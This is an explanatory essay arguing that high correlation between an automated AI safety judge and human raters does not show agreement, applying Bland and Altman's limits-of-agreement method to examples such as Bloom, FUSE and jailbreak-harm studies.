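# Why correlation with human ratings does not validate an automated safety judge

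## What is an automated safety judge, and how is it usually validated?

An automated safety judge is a language model or classifier that scores or labels another model's output on a safety criterion, such as whether the output gives usable help with a crime. Researchers use judges where they once used human raters. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) calls automated judges standard in recent safety work and uses a judge to produce every harm rate it reports.

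To justify replacing human raters with an automated judge, researchers usually have people score a small sample of outputs, run the judge on the same sample, and report how closely the two sets of scores correlate. If the correlation is high, they use the judge alone to score everything else. Hospitals face the same problem when they want to replace an established instrument with a cheaper one. Medical statisticians rejected correlation as a test for this decades ago, and their objections apply to safety judges with little change.

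### From one prompt to a violation rate

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) introduced an open-source tool from the AI company Anthropic that uses language models to write behavioural tests, run them and score the results. One of its tests concerns delusional sycophancy, a model's tendency to encourage a user's delusions. A language model first writes a scenario, such as one in which a user believes he can talk to his pet by telepathy. It then plays that user for five turns with the target model, the model being tested. The judge reads the finished transcript and scores, from 1 to 10, how strongly the target model showed the behaviour.

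Bloom's published benchmark counts a transcript as an instance of the behaviour if it scores 7 or above. After 100 such conversations, the headline figure is the share that meet this threshold. Bloom calls this the elicitation rate. The general term is violation rate, or attack success rate when the test uses jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

Other evaluations vary the steps. *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies whether compressing a model changes its resistance to jailbreaks. Its judge, GPT-4o, scores responses using a written rubric that runs from 0 (complete refusal) through 3 (full and detailed help) to 5 (help that a complete novice could act on). The paper reports the average score and sets no threshold. Many other judges return only "safe" or "unsafe" instead of a score.

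Automated judges replace human raters mainly because there are too many transcripts for people to read. Bloom's first benchmark covered 16 models and four behaviours, with three sets of 100 conversations for each combination. That makes 19,200 transcripts, and at five minutes each, reading them all once would take a person 1,600 hours. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites cost and time as the reason for using a judge even though it had only 480 responses to rate. Anthropic considers the range of behaviours worth testing far too wide for researchers to cover by hand, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*. Using a judge also spares human raters the hours of reading about violence, abuse and self-harm that a harm benchmark involves.

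### Pearson and Spearman correlation

Pearson correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. For each output, take the distance of the human score *x* from the average human score, and the distance of the judge score *y* from the average judge score. Multiply the two distances, add up the products, and divide by a term that keeps the result between −1 and 1:

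r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[ Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)² ]

Spearman correlation, written *ρ*, is the same calculation applied to ranks, with the lowest score ranked 1, the next lowest 2, and so on. If no scores tie, it simplifies to ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between an output's two ranks and *n* is the number of outputs.

Here are invented scores for five transcripts on a scale like Bloom's.

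| Transcript | Human score | Judge score | Human rank | Judge rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 6 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 7 | 9 | 5 | 5 |

The averages are 4 and 5. The products of the distances from those averages add up to 35, and the squared distances add up to 26 and 50, so r = 35/√1300, or about 0.97. Only A and B swap places in the ranking, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 0.90. Either figure would count as excellent in most papers. At a threshold of 7, however, one of the five transcripts is a violation by the human scores and two are by the judge scores, so the judge's violation rate is twice as high. Adding a point to every judge score would change neither correlation, because r depends on distances from each rater's own average and ρ depends on ranks.

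### The Bloom validation

Gupta and colleagues first refined the judge's instructions over several rounds, correcting failures they found by reading transcripts. They then froze the setup and scored 40 transcripts by hand. The transcripts covered 12 behaviours, including blackmail, sycophancy and self-promotion, and were picked from across the range of scores. Eleven judge models (12 according to the appendix) scored the same transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the human scores, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. The team considered most of the others acceptable but thought two OpenAI models, OSS 120b and o4 mini, looked less suitable.

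With only 40 transcripts, the figure of 0.86 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.72 to 0.93, using a common approximation. The sample covers 12 behaviours with only three or four transcripts for each, too few to show whether the judge handles blackmail as well as flattery. Gupta and colleagues point out that the two Claude models probably did best partly because the team had tuned the instructions on those models' mistakes.

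They did not stop at the correlation, which puts Bloom ahead of much of the field. They sorted the transcripts into low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10) scores and compared the judge's sorting with the human one. Agreement was best in the low and high groups. They also reread the few transcripts that one side had put in the low group and the other in the high group, and found no systematic error, only technical jargon and behaviours open to more than one reading. Finally, they had judges score each of 50 transcripts five times. The Claude models almost never changed a score, while GPT-5 varied a good deal. (Repeatability of this kind is necessary, but a judge can also repeat the same mistake five times.)

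The grouped comparison is the most useful of these checks because its high group begins at 7, which is also Bloom's headline threshold. The review of disagreements is less useful because it covers only low-against-high conflicts, and the errors that matter for a threshold at 7 are the ones near 7. If people score a transcript 6 and the judge scores it 7, the transcript adds to the violation rate, but the review would not include it. Gupta and colleagues say they care most that the judge is right at the extremes, but that seems to me the wrong place to check a judge when the cut-off is in the upper middle of the scale.

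A separate test checked whether the whole pipeline could distinguish a normal model from one instructed to misbehave. For nine of ten odd behaviours, the instructed model had a clearly higher rate. For the tenth, self-promotion, the normal model promoted itself about as much. This is good evidence that more of a behaviour produces a higher figure. It doesn't show whether a rate of, say, 30% should be 20%, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true rates.

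Anthropic has since merged Bloom with Petri, the broader auditing tool behind its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* documents the current version, in which a language model also writes the 1–10 rubric for each new behaviour, and the example configuration names a newer judge, Claude Opus 4.6. The 0.86 correlation was measured with an older judge and older instructions, so anyone who relies on it for the new setup is assuming that it still holds.

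### What other papers report

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, audited 24 papers on language models as evaluators. None of the 24 is specifically about safety, but safety researchers borrow methods from this literature. The statistic reported mostly depended on the type of output the judge produced. Eleven papers dealt mainly with graded scores, and at least eight of those reported correlations, often several. Papers whose judges picked the better of two responses or gave a yes-or-no verdict tended to report accuracy, percentage agreement or win rates.

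The papers rarely stated how they had treated ties, invalid outputs, refusals, and verdicts of "cannot assess". Rao and Callison-Burch work through an example of 100 items in which the judge, the human or both sometimes decline to decide. The same judgments give an accuracy of 71% if those items are dropped, 70% if each "cannot assess" counts as a "no", and 60% if it counts as a third category.

Judges sometimes refuse to judge, which matters especially in safety work. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026), five models compared ordinary chatbot answers, and Claude Opus 5.5 refused 76 of 10,000 requests. Judges in a safety benchmark see much more harmful material. If refusals cluster on the most harmful outputs, dropping the refused cases removes the outputs the benchmark is meant to count.

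Some papers treat a high correlation as enough to validate a judge. *AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) tested 21 models for disability bias by asking each question twice, once neutrally and once with a disability mentioned. Three annotators scored 1,200 responses from two of the models. The three candidate judges reached Spearman correlations between 0.78 and 0.86 with the human scores, which the paper describes as "confirming their reliability". An appendix also reports weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large differences more than small ones, with values from 0.80 to 0.87.

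The main result in AccessEval is the share of question pairs in which the answer to the disability version scores at least 5% lower than the answer to the neutral version. If the neutral answer scores 8 out of 10, that is a gap of 0.4 points. Readers can trust the result only if they know that the judge's errors on the *difference* between two answers are smaller than that gap. A correlation or weighted kappa on the separate scores doesn't measure those errors.

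Yang and colleagues go further and conclude from correlation alone that their judge's ratings accurately reflect actual harmfulness. Six graduate students rated one target model's responses to one jailbreak benchmark, and the Pearson correlations with GPT-4o's ratings ranged from 0.91 to 0.95. But they calculated a separate correlation for each compression method, while their results compare methods with each other. For example, they report an average harm score of 2.92 for the uncompressed model and 2.68 for one compressed version. Compressed models often produce garbled attempts at harmful answers. If the judge scored all the answers from one compressed version a quarter of a point too low, every correlation would stay the same, but the comparison would be wrong.

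Some papers validate their judges better than this. *Chain of Risk* (2026) reports Pearson correlations of about 0.80 between judges and people on 80 samples, but also gives the correlations between human annotators (0.74 and 0.78) and the agreement on the unsafe label itself. *DailySafe* (2026) reports agreement instead of correlation, and its judge matched manual safety decisions on 269 of 300 interactions. Correlations are also not always high. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found values from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69, across 13 studies of healthcare judges, and it advises interpreting correlation and agreement separately.

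### Ratings, rates and rankings

Saying that a safety judge "works" can mean that it reproduces the rating of a single output, the violation rate across many outputs, or a ranking of models. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) reports average ratings, pass rates and a ranking of 24 models, all from one judge. To validate the judge, Petrova and Burden had five people rate each of 50 scenarios on a 1–5 scale. The Pearson correlation was 0.84 and the Spearman correlation was 0.75.

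The relevant evidence for single ratings is the size of the individual errors. Petrova and Burden report that the judge was off by 0.54 points on average and was within one point of the human mean in 84% of scenarios. When they sorted the scores into pass, borderline and fail, the judge and humans agreed only 70% of the time. They had deliberately included many middling cases, so agreement on an ordinary mix might be higher. Individual errors matter most when someone acts on each verdict, for instance to block a response or clean a training set. Medical statisticians describe such errors with limits of agreement, the range expected to contain about 95% of the differences between two methods.

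A judge can mislabel many individual responses and still produce an accurate violation rate if its errors cancel out. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, the best of four judges agreed with human labels on 93% of 200 responses. Of its 14 errors, 13 were unsafe responses that it labeled safe, so it counted 100 unsafe responses where people counted 112. If the errors had split evenly, agreement would still have been 93%, but the count would have been correct. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found a larger gap of the same kind. The stricter of its clinicians rated 52% of 50 answers appropriate, and all four of its judges gave rates 14 to 32 percentage points higher. A benchmark that publishes rates therefore needs to compare the judge's rate directly with the human rate.

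Rankings are different again. A judge that is equally lenient towards every model can still put them in the right order, so the evidence has to come from comparing whole rankings. *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark for following instructions, shows how far the levels can separate. Its three judges differed on how high the scores should be and agreed only moderately on single items, but ranked 14 models almost identically, with Spearman correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. (These are judges compared with each other, so all three could share an error.)

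Han and Kim compared five judges with human votes. All five had low agreement with the votes on single comparisons, with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, between 0.05 and 0.30. Despite this, some judges ranked nine systems in nearly the same order as the human votes did, while others ranked them very differently. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, ranged from 0.17 to 0.89.

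How closely a judge's ranking correlates with a human ranking depends on which models are compared. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a paper on search engines, points out that adding more systems of widely varying quality raises the correlation, even if the judge cannot tell the best ones apart. Petrova and Burden's ranking also covers a wide range, with scores from 2.92 to 4.66, so almost any sensible judge would get the top and bottom right. But the 13 models in places 6 to 18 lie within 0.55 points of each other, and a validation on 50 scenarios cannot establish whether human raters would put them in the same order.

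## Why did medical statisticians reject correlation as evidence of agreement?

Doctors often can't measure directly what they want to know. The volume of blood the heart pumps with each beat, for example, is difficult or risky to measure directly in a living patient, so hospitals use indirect methods. When someone develops a cheaper or gentler method, researchers can compare it only with the established one, which has errors of its own. In calibration, a technician tests an instrument on known quantities, but in a method comparison nobody knows the true value. Researchers can only ask how far apart the two methods' readings are likely to be, and whether a gap of that size would change how doctors treat a patient.

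The same goes for safety judges, because the human raters they might replace make mistakes and disagree with each other.

### From Mainland to the Lancet paper

Donald Mainland, an anatomist who became professor of medical statistics at New York University, objected to correlation in a 1952 textbook. He wrote that even a coefficient of 0.95 or higher does not show whether the differences between two readings are "trivial or serious" for the purpose in hand. In 1955 he proposed instead subtracting the easier method's reading from the standard method's reading for each subject. The average of these differences is the systematic error, and their standard deviation (roughly, their typical distance from that average) is the random error. The statistician Douglas Altman, who wrote about Mainland for the James Lind Library, traces similar ideas in Mainland's work back to 1938, but they didn't catch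 on.

Clinical chemists came to the same view by experiment. In the early 1970s, laboratories most often justified a new method by its correlation with the old one, as Westgard recalled in *Use and Interpretation of Common Statistical Tests in Method Comparison Studies* (2008). He and Marian Hunt created data sets with known types and amounts of error to see how each common statistic changed. Their 1973 abstract, which Westgard QC's *POC INR* reprints, reports that *r* is sensitive only to random error. If a new analyser reads 10% too high on every sample, *r* does not change. Westgard and Hunt concluded that a laboratory should estimate the size of the errors and then judge whether it can tolerate them.

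Altman and J. Martin Bland, two British statisticians who worked closely with clinicians, each encountered the problem of using correlation to judge agreement around 1978, as they describe in *Agreed Statistics* (Bland and Altman, 2012). A cardiologist brought Bland a paper that compared two ways of measuring the heart's output per beat. The two methods correlated across patients, but when the researchers took several pairs of readings on each of 20 patients, they found a significant correlation in only one patient and concluded that the methods did not agree. Bland saw that this didn't follow, because if a patient's true value stays constant, repeated readings vary only through measurement error, and the errors of two separate methods should be unrelated. Chance alone would produce one significant result in 20, however well or badly the methods agreed. Altman had met the reverse case in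 a study of leg circumference, where even the least reliable measurement had a correlation of 0.99 between two observers.

Bland and Altman presented their own method at a statistics conference in 1981. They thought it so obvious that they expected someone to say Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, had done it in 1932, but nobody did. *The Statistician* published the paper in 1983, and medical researchers kept using correlation. Their colleagues urged them to write a version for doctors, which *The Lancet* published as *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* (Bland and Altman, 1986).

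### Five arguments against correlation

The 1986 paper gives five reasons why a high *r* does not show that two methods agree. The most basic is that *r* measures how strongly two sets of readings are related, not the agreement between them. When one method's readings are plotted against the other's, perfect agreement means that every point lies on the line of equality, where both readings are the same. Perfect positive correlation only requires the points to lie on a rising straight line, which can be any such line.

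It follows that a change of scale in one method can ruin the agreement and leave the correlation untouched. The proof takes two lines. Replace every score *y* by *a* + *by*, where *b* is positive. The average changes in the same way, so each distance from the average grows by the factor *b*, which then cancels:

(a + by) − (a + bȳ) = b(y − ȳ)

r′ = b Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[ Σ(x − x̄)² × b² Σ(y − ȳ)² ] = r

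Spearman's ρ does not change either, since the ranks stay the same.

Bland and Altman illustrate this with skinfold calipers, which doctors use to estimate body fat. The calipers pinch a fold of skin and so measure two thicknesses of fat. Halving each reading gives figures that correlate perfectly with the full readings, but the two are not interchangeable. Similarly, a judge that always gave half the human score would have a correlation of 1, but on a ten-point scale its highest possible score would be 5, below a threshold of 7.

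Measurements from two instruments can be highly correlated even when one instrument tends to read higher than the other. *Applying the Right Statistics* (Bland and Altman, 2003) discusses two machines for measuring bone density in the arm. Their readings had a correlation of 0.98 across 377 measurements, but nearly all the points lay on one side of the line of equality because one machine tended to read 0.02 g/cm² higher. In another study, ultrasound and magnetic resonance imaging gave kidney volumes that differed by about 25% on average, and a correlation coefficient would not have shown this difference at all.

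Correlation also rises with the spread of true values in the sample, so a study that covers the whole range of patients will almost certainly report a high correlation.

Many papers also test whether the correlation differs significantly from zero. Bland and Altman call this test irrelevant, since it would be amazing if two methods designed to measure the same quantity were unrelated. *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments* (Zaki, Bulgiba and colleagues, 2012) describes an example of this mistake. Researchers compared three ways of measuring how much fat 658 people ate. The correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.58, all highly significant, and the researchers reported good concordance.

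The fifth argument is that readings can correlate well and still be too far apart to use. One study compared two methods of estimating how long a pregnancy had lasted at birth, and found a correlation of 0.85. Babies at 35 weeks by one method were anywhere from 34 to 39.5 weeks by the other, which can be the difference between premature and full-term. (For comparison, the best judge in the Bloom validation had a Spearman correlation of 0.86.) Another team found a correlation of 0.992 between two instruments for measuring breath. When they connected the instruments in series, so that both measured the same puff of air, the correlation rose to 0.996, which they called a "material improvement". If a correlation above 0.99 can still be materially improved, 0.85 is not high for two methods that are supposed to be interchangeable.

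### The peak-flow example

Peak expiratory flow is the fastest rate at which a person can blow air out, measured in litres per minute (l/min). Bland and Altman illustrated their method by comparing a large Wright peak flow meter with a smaller "mini" version. Bland tested 17 colleagues and relatives, twice with each meter, in random order. The comparison uses only the first reading from each meter, and these readings have a correlation of 0.94.

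The analysis starts by subtracting one reading from the other for each person. From the *n* differences *d*, calculate the mean difference d̄, which estimates the systematic bias, and the standard deviation *s*:

s = √[ Σ(d − d̄)² / (n − 1) ]

limits of agreement = d̄ − 1.96s and d̄ + 1.96s

If the differences roughly follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them should lie between these limits. The 1986 paper rounds 1.96 up to 2. For the two meters, d̄ is −2.1 l/min and *s* is 38.8 l/min, so the limits are −79.7 and 75.5 l/min.

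These differences are the large meter's reading minus the mini meter's, so the mini meter may read about 80 l/min above the large one or 76 below it. (The paper's sentence swaps "above" and "below", but its raw data show that one person blew 178 on the large meter and 259 on the mini.) Bland and Altman considered this unacceptable for clinical use. They suggested that a difference of up to 10 l/min would not affect a patient's treatment, and only five of the 17 people had readings that close. The readings ranged from 178 to 658, so a gap of 80 looks small on a scatter diagram.

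With only 17 people, the limits themselves are uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals are:

for the mean difference: d̄ ± t × s/√n

for each limit of agreement: limit ± t × √(3s²/n)

Here *t* comes from the t distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom and is 2.12 for 17 people. The 3 is rounded from 2.92. The variance of d̄ is s²/n and the variance of *s* is about s²/2n. Multiplying *s* by 1.96 multiplies its variance by 3.84, so the two variances add up to about 2.92s²/n.

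The interval for the lower limit runs from −114 to −45 l/min, and the interval for the upper limit from 41 to 110. Even at the favourable end of both intervals, the meters can differ by more than 40 l/min in either direction. So the sample is too small to estimate the limits precisely but large enough to reject the mini meter. In 2003, Bland and Altman worked through a comparison of two ultrasound methods for measuring the cervix. With 231 cases, it estimated limits of about ±6 mm to within 0.7 mm each. With 40 cases, the size of Bloom's validation, each limit is uncertain by slightly more than half a standard deviation either way.

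*The Lancet*'s deputy editor cut the paragraph about confidence intervals when shortening the paper, but it was restored at Bland's request.

### When a small bias is acceptable

The 1986 paper also gives an example of a successful replacement. A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen without piercing the skin. On average, it read 0.42 percentage points lower than an established oxygen saturation monitor, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.70. The limits of agreement were −2.0 and 2.8 percentage points. Bland and Altman concluded that doctors could use the oximeter in place of the monitor, because differences of that size would not matter clinically.

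Many researchers had tried to judge agreement with a t-test, which checks whether the mean difference is distinguishable from zero. It would have given the wrong answer for both instruments. The oximeter would have failed because its bias was statistically significant, although it was good enough. The mini meter's readings could be wrong by 80 l/min, but large errors in opposite directions cancelled out in the mean. The interval for its bias ran from −22 to 18 l/min, which includes zero, so it would have passed.

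Another common method was to fit a regression line and check whether its slope was 1. In a 2003 article, Bland and Altman simulated 100 true values and added random error to them twice, which gave two sets of measurements with no bias between them. The fitted slope was 0.84, with an interval of 0.74 to 0.94, so a test would have wrongly indicated a bias. The slope was below 1 because random error in the measurement on the horizontal axis flattens the line. For the same reason, a slope below 1 in a regression of judge scores on human scores does not by itself show that the judge underrates the worst outputs.

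### Checking the assumptions

A single pair of limits describes the differences well only if their bias and spread are about the same for low and high readings. Bland and Altman check this by plotting each difference against the mean of the two readings. The points form a level band if the bias is constant and a sloping band if it changes with the size of the measurement. *Linear regression analysis for comparing two measurers or methods of measurement* calls a constant gap between methods fixed bias and a steadily widening one proportional bias. If the band fans out, the errors are larger for high readings, so the limits will be too wide for low readings and too narrow for high ones.

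If the differences spread out as the readings get larger, taking logarithms of the readings often makes the spread more even. The limits of agreement can then be expressed as ratios. In one comparison of two heart ultrasound measurements, one reading was between 0.80 and 1.27 times the other in about 95% of cases. The differences should also be roughly normally distributed, which you can check with a histogram, but Bland and Altman say this matters less.

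Some researchers argued that the horizontal axis should show the established method because it is presumably more accurate. Bland and Altman (1995) explain in *Comparing methods of measurement* why this is misleading. If *S* is the standard reading and *T* the new one, a value of *S* that happens to be too high makes *T* − *S* too low, so the plot slopes downwards even if the bias is constant. If the two methods' readings have equal variance and correlation ρ, the expected correlation between *T* − *S* and *S* is −√((1 − ρ)/2).

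They tested this on 200 pairs of blood pressure readings, one from the finger and one from the arm. The difference (finger minus arm) had a correlation of −0.14 with the arm reading, the standard, so the bias seemed to shrink as blood pressure rose. But the difference had a correlation of +0.44 with the finger reading, which suggested that the bias grew. Its correlation with the average of the two readings was 0.17, a weak upward trend.

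Plotting the difference against the average works because the covariance of *T* − *S* with *T* + *S* is the variance of *T* minus the variance of *S*, which is zero when both methods vary equally. But if one method has much more random error than the other, the variances differ and the plot can slope without any real trend. Zaki and colleagues mention critics who rejected the plot for this reason. Bland and Altman had already acknowledged the possibility in 1995, but they expected the slope to be noticeable only when one method was considerably noisier. Determining whether unequal error explains a slope requires repeated readings with each method.

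### Repeatability

Two readings with the same meter on the same person also differ. Bland and Altman summarise this with a repeatability coefficient, which is twice the standard deviation of the differences between repeated readings. About 95% of repeat readings should differ by less than this. The coefficient was 43 l/min for the large meter and 56 for the mini. (Much of the mini meter's figure comes from one person, who blew 364 and then 460. Bland and Altman suspected a technical fault but kept the reading.)

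Poor repeatability limits how well any two methods can agree. The differences between repeated readings on the large meter have a standard deviation of 21.6 l/min, so a single reading has an error of about 21.6/√2, or 15 l/min. Even a perfect mini meter would therefore have had limits of agreement of about ±30 l/min against the large meter. If the random error seen in both meters' repeated readings were the only source of disagreement, the limits would be about ±50 l/min. The actual limits were nearly ±80 l/min, so random error seems to explain only part of the disagreement, though a sample of 17 people leaves this uncertain.

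Averaging repeated readings makes two methods look closer than single readings would. When Bland and Altman averaged each person's two readings on each meter, the standard deviation of the differences fell from 38.8 to 33.2. To recover the figure for single readings they add back the error that averaging removed:

s_c = √( s_D² + s₁²/4 + s₂²/4 )

Here s_D is the standard deviation of the differences between the averages, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the differences between repeated readings on each meter. The result is 37.7, close to the original 38.8. Judge validations often compare the judge with an average of several raters. Limits calculated from such an average will usually be too narrow to describe how far the judge differs from one rater.

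### How close is close enough?

Bland and Altman call the acceptable width of the limits of agreement a clinical decision, not a statistical one. They want researchers to make it before the analysis, partly because it also determines how large a sample they need. A difference too small to matter in routine monitoring might matter a great deal when a doctor is deciding whether to operate. For a judge, the corresponding figure is the acceptance margin, the largest error that would not change the decision.

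Setting the limit in advance keeps researchers from accepting whatever level of agreement they happen to find. This is hard to do where no standard exists. *Acceptability Limits for Inter-instrument Variability in Viral Serological Tests* (2026) says that laboratories must set acceptable limits beforehand, on clinical, biological or industry grounds. It found no industry standard for its instruments, so it derived a 5% limit from the same data it was testing. The paper states that this limit needs checking elsewhere. Using it to test those same instruments is circular, because a noisier pair would have produced a wider limit.

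The margin also has to be realistic. Bland and Altman give 10 l/min as an example of a harmless difference, but even a perfect meter would fail a test with that margin if researchers compared it with single readings from the large meter. They would need a better reference, such as the average of several readings, before they could test the new instrument.

### How far practice changed

Bland and Altman blamed the popularity of correlation on pattern recognition and imitation. A researcher plots one method's measurements against the other's, finds a similar plot in a textbook beside the formula for *r*, and calculates *r*. Other researchers then copy the method from the published paper. Referees sometimes complained when a paper left out the correlation, even if its authors had explained why.

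The 1986 paper became the most cited article in *The Lancet*'s history. It had more than 27,000 citations by the time Altman and Bland published a retrospective, *Assessing agreement between methods of measurement*. But researchers can cite the method without using it. In one study of hip disease, researchers comparing two types of scan wrote that they had followed Bland and Altman, although they reported correlation coefficients and no limits of agreement.

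Zaki and colleagues reviewed 210 studies from 2007 to 2009 that compared medical instruments that give numerical readings. Of these, 178 (85%) used limits of agreement. Correlation was used in 58 (28%), often alongside the limits, and 20 (10%) relied entirely on correlation or other unsuitable methods. The search terms included the word "agreement", which probably favoured researchers who already knew the distinction, so the true share using limits of agreement may have been lower. Zaki and colleagues also warn that one in ten validated instruments in clinical use may be inaccurate. That goes too far, because a badly tested instrument can still be accurate, and they counted studies, not instruments in use.

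Comparisons between raters are the closest medical equivalent of validating a judge, and the evidence from them is less encouraging. *A Critical Review of Statistical Methods for Assessing Agreement Between Continuous Measurements* covered 189 comparisons published in 2001, of which 149 concerned the consistency of raters and only 40 the agreement of methods. Of the 222 analyses, 53 used Pearson correlation, 25 used limits of agreement, and 118 used the intraclass correlation, which is related to *r*. Some forms of the intraclass correlation fall when one rater scores consistently higher, but it still depends on the spread of the sample. These articles are older than the ones Zaki and colleagues reviewed, which may explain some of the difference.

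## How do you measure a judge's systematic bias and the spread of its errors?

To apply Bland and Altman's method to a judge, an evaluator subtracts the human score from the judge score for every transcript in the validation sample. Two invented judges show why a validation needs both the bias and the limits of agreement. Ten transcripts have the human scores below, and the threshold is 7, so the human violation rate is 60%. Judge A scores every transcript 2 points too low. Judge B's scores alternate between 1 point too high and 1 point too low.

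| | Scores on the ten transcripts | *r* with human scores | Bias | Limits of agreement | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 10 | | | | 60% |
| Judge A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8 | 1.00 | −2 | −2 to −2 | 20% |
| Judge B | 4, 3, 6, 5, 8, 6, 9, 7, 10, 9 | 0.89 | 0 | −2.1 to +2.1 | 50% |

Choosing by correlation would favor judge A, even though it finds only a third of the violations that people find. Judge B puts only one transcript on the wrong side of the threshold, the second of the two that people scored 7.

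### Can a correction rescue judge A?

Judge A is easy to fix, because adding 2 to every score or lowering the threshold to 5 makes it match the human ratings exactly. No such adjustment would help judge B. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) treats rank correlation as the only useful measure of accuracy for a similar reason. Language models tend to score proposals higher than experts do, but researchers can rescale the scores by subtracting and multiplying.

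That is reasonable for grants, because funders use the panel's scores to rank proposals. The reply is also right that *r* measures how close a judge could get to the human scores after the best straight-line correction. But *r* doesn't contain the correction. Someone has to calculate the differences to find out that judge A needs 2 extra points, and the published violation rate is still 20% until they apply the correction.

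The correction also works only if the bias is known and stable. The more the differences vary, the less precisely a sample estimates the bias, and this spread can be large. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compared scores from nine people and two small, locally run models, which rated 300 answers for general quality from 0 to 100. On average, Llama 3 8B scored 23.0 points above the human average (95% interval 20.3 to 25.7) and Qwen2.5 7B scored 9.5 points above (7.0 to 12.0). Their correlations with the human ratings were only 0.28 and 0.34.

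The width of those intervals is enough to estimate the limits of agreement. A 95% interval extends about 1.96*s*/√*n* either side of the mean, so *s* is roughly 24 points for Llama and 22 for Qwen. The limits are therefore about −24 to +70 for Llama and −33 to +52 for Qwen. Subtracting 23 from all of Llama's scores would remove the bias, but single scores could still be wrong by up to 47 points in either direction. With a validation sample of 40 answers instead of 300, the bias would be uncertain by nearly 8 points either way.

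A stable bias is one that stays the same when the material changes. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a workplace experiment, a language model graded documents from two tasks. It scored 4.2 points above the human average on one task and 5.5 above it on the other, so a correction learned on the first task would leave 1.3 points of bias on the second. The gap did not differ significantly between the experiment's treatment groups, which matters more for its conclusions. But only 61 documents had two complete human ratings, so the check could easily have missed a moderate difference. (For a safety benchmark, the worst case is a bias that differs between target models.)

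A judge's measured bias also depends on whose scores it is compared with. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), five language models judged assessments of merchants' risk and scored them 0.46 points higher on average than 26 payment experts did. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged its own work, it was 0.31 points stricter than the other judges but 0.20 points more lenient than the experts. Comparing the judges only with each other would have hidden the leniency they share.

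### Bias that changes along the scale

Judge A's bias is constant, but a bias can also be proportional, meaning that the error grows or shrinks as the scores rise. For example, a judge might place every transcript halfway between its human score and 7, so that a 3 becomes a 5 and a 10 becomes an 8.5. On the ten transcripts above, this judge's average bias is only +0.15 and its limits of agreement are −2.0 to +2.3, almost the same as judge B's. Doubling its scores and subtracting 7 would remove all of its errors, but no such formula would correct judge B, because judge B's errors follow no pattern in the scores.

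The plot of differences against means tells the two apart. Judge B's points form a nearly level band, while the halfway judge's points lie on a falling line. When the plot slopes or fans out, sloping limits can replace the single pair. MedCalc's *Bland–Altman Plot*, documentation for a statistics program, gives the method. Fit a line to the differences *D* against the means *M*, with intercept b₀ and slope b₁. Then take the absolute size of each residual (the distance of a point from that line) and fit a second line to those sizes, with intercept c₀ and slope c₁:

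limits at M = (b₀ + b₁M) ± 2.46 × (c₀ + c₁M)

The factor 2.46 comes from the normal distribution, in which the average absolute residual is about 0.8 standard deviations. Dividing by 0.8 gives the standard deviation, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives the limits. The halfway judge's limits coincide with the sloping line because the line accounts for all of the judge's bias and the residuals are zero.

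*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest safety example. It is a framework for testing whether models would help with chemical or biological misuse. The judge, GPT-4o mini, gives each conversation a defence score, where 100 means the target model fully resisted. It also gives a harm score to each answer from a separate set of questions, where 100 means the most usable dangerous content. Three experts scored 50 conversations and 50 answers without seeing the judge's scores.

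The judge's Spearman correlation with the experts' average was 0.78 for defence and 0.63 for harm. Its bias was +23.8 points for defence (limits of agreement −28 to +75) and +18.4 points for harm (limits −14 to +50). Because high scores are good for defence but bad for harm, the judge was too lenient about defence and too severe about harm.

Both biases varied across cases. The table gives the median difference (judge minus experts) for cases that most of the experts called safe, borderline or unsafe.

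| Experts' verdict | Defence score | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | +3.5 | +31.7 |
| Borderline | +33.2 | +25.5 |
| Unsafe | +46.0 | +2.3 |

The two patterns are the same failure in terms of scores, since the gap between the judge's and the experts' scores shrinks as the experts' score rises. Jin and colleagues describe them as failures in opposite directions, which is correct in terms of danger, because unsafe conversations get low defence scores while unsafe answers get high harm scores. Because the gap varies, subtracting a constant 23.8 from the defence scores would leave a typical safe conversation about 20 points too low and a typical unsafe one about 22 points too high.

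Some of this slope could be an artefact of sorting by the experts' verdicts, like the false trend in Bland and Altman's blood pressure data. But Jin and colleagues also sorted the conversations by the judge's own verdicts, which pushes the trend the other way, and the average gap still rose from +17 for "safe" to +31 for "borderline" and +40 for "unsafe". The slope in the defence scores is therefore real. The judge gives no verdict on harm, so the harm scores can't be checked this way.

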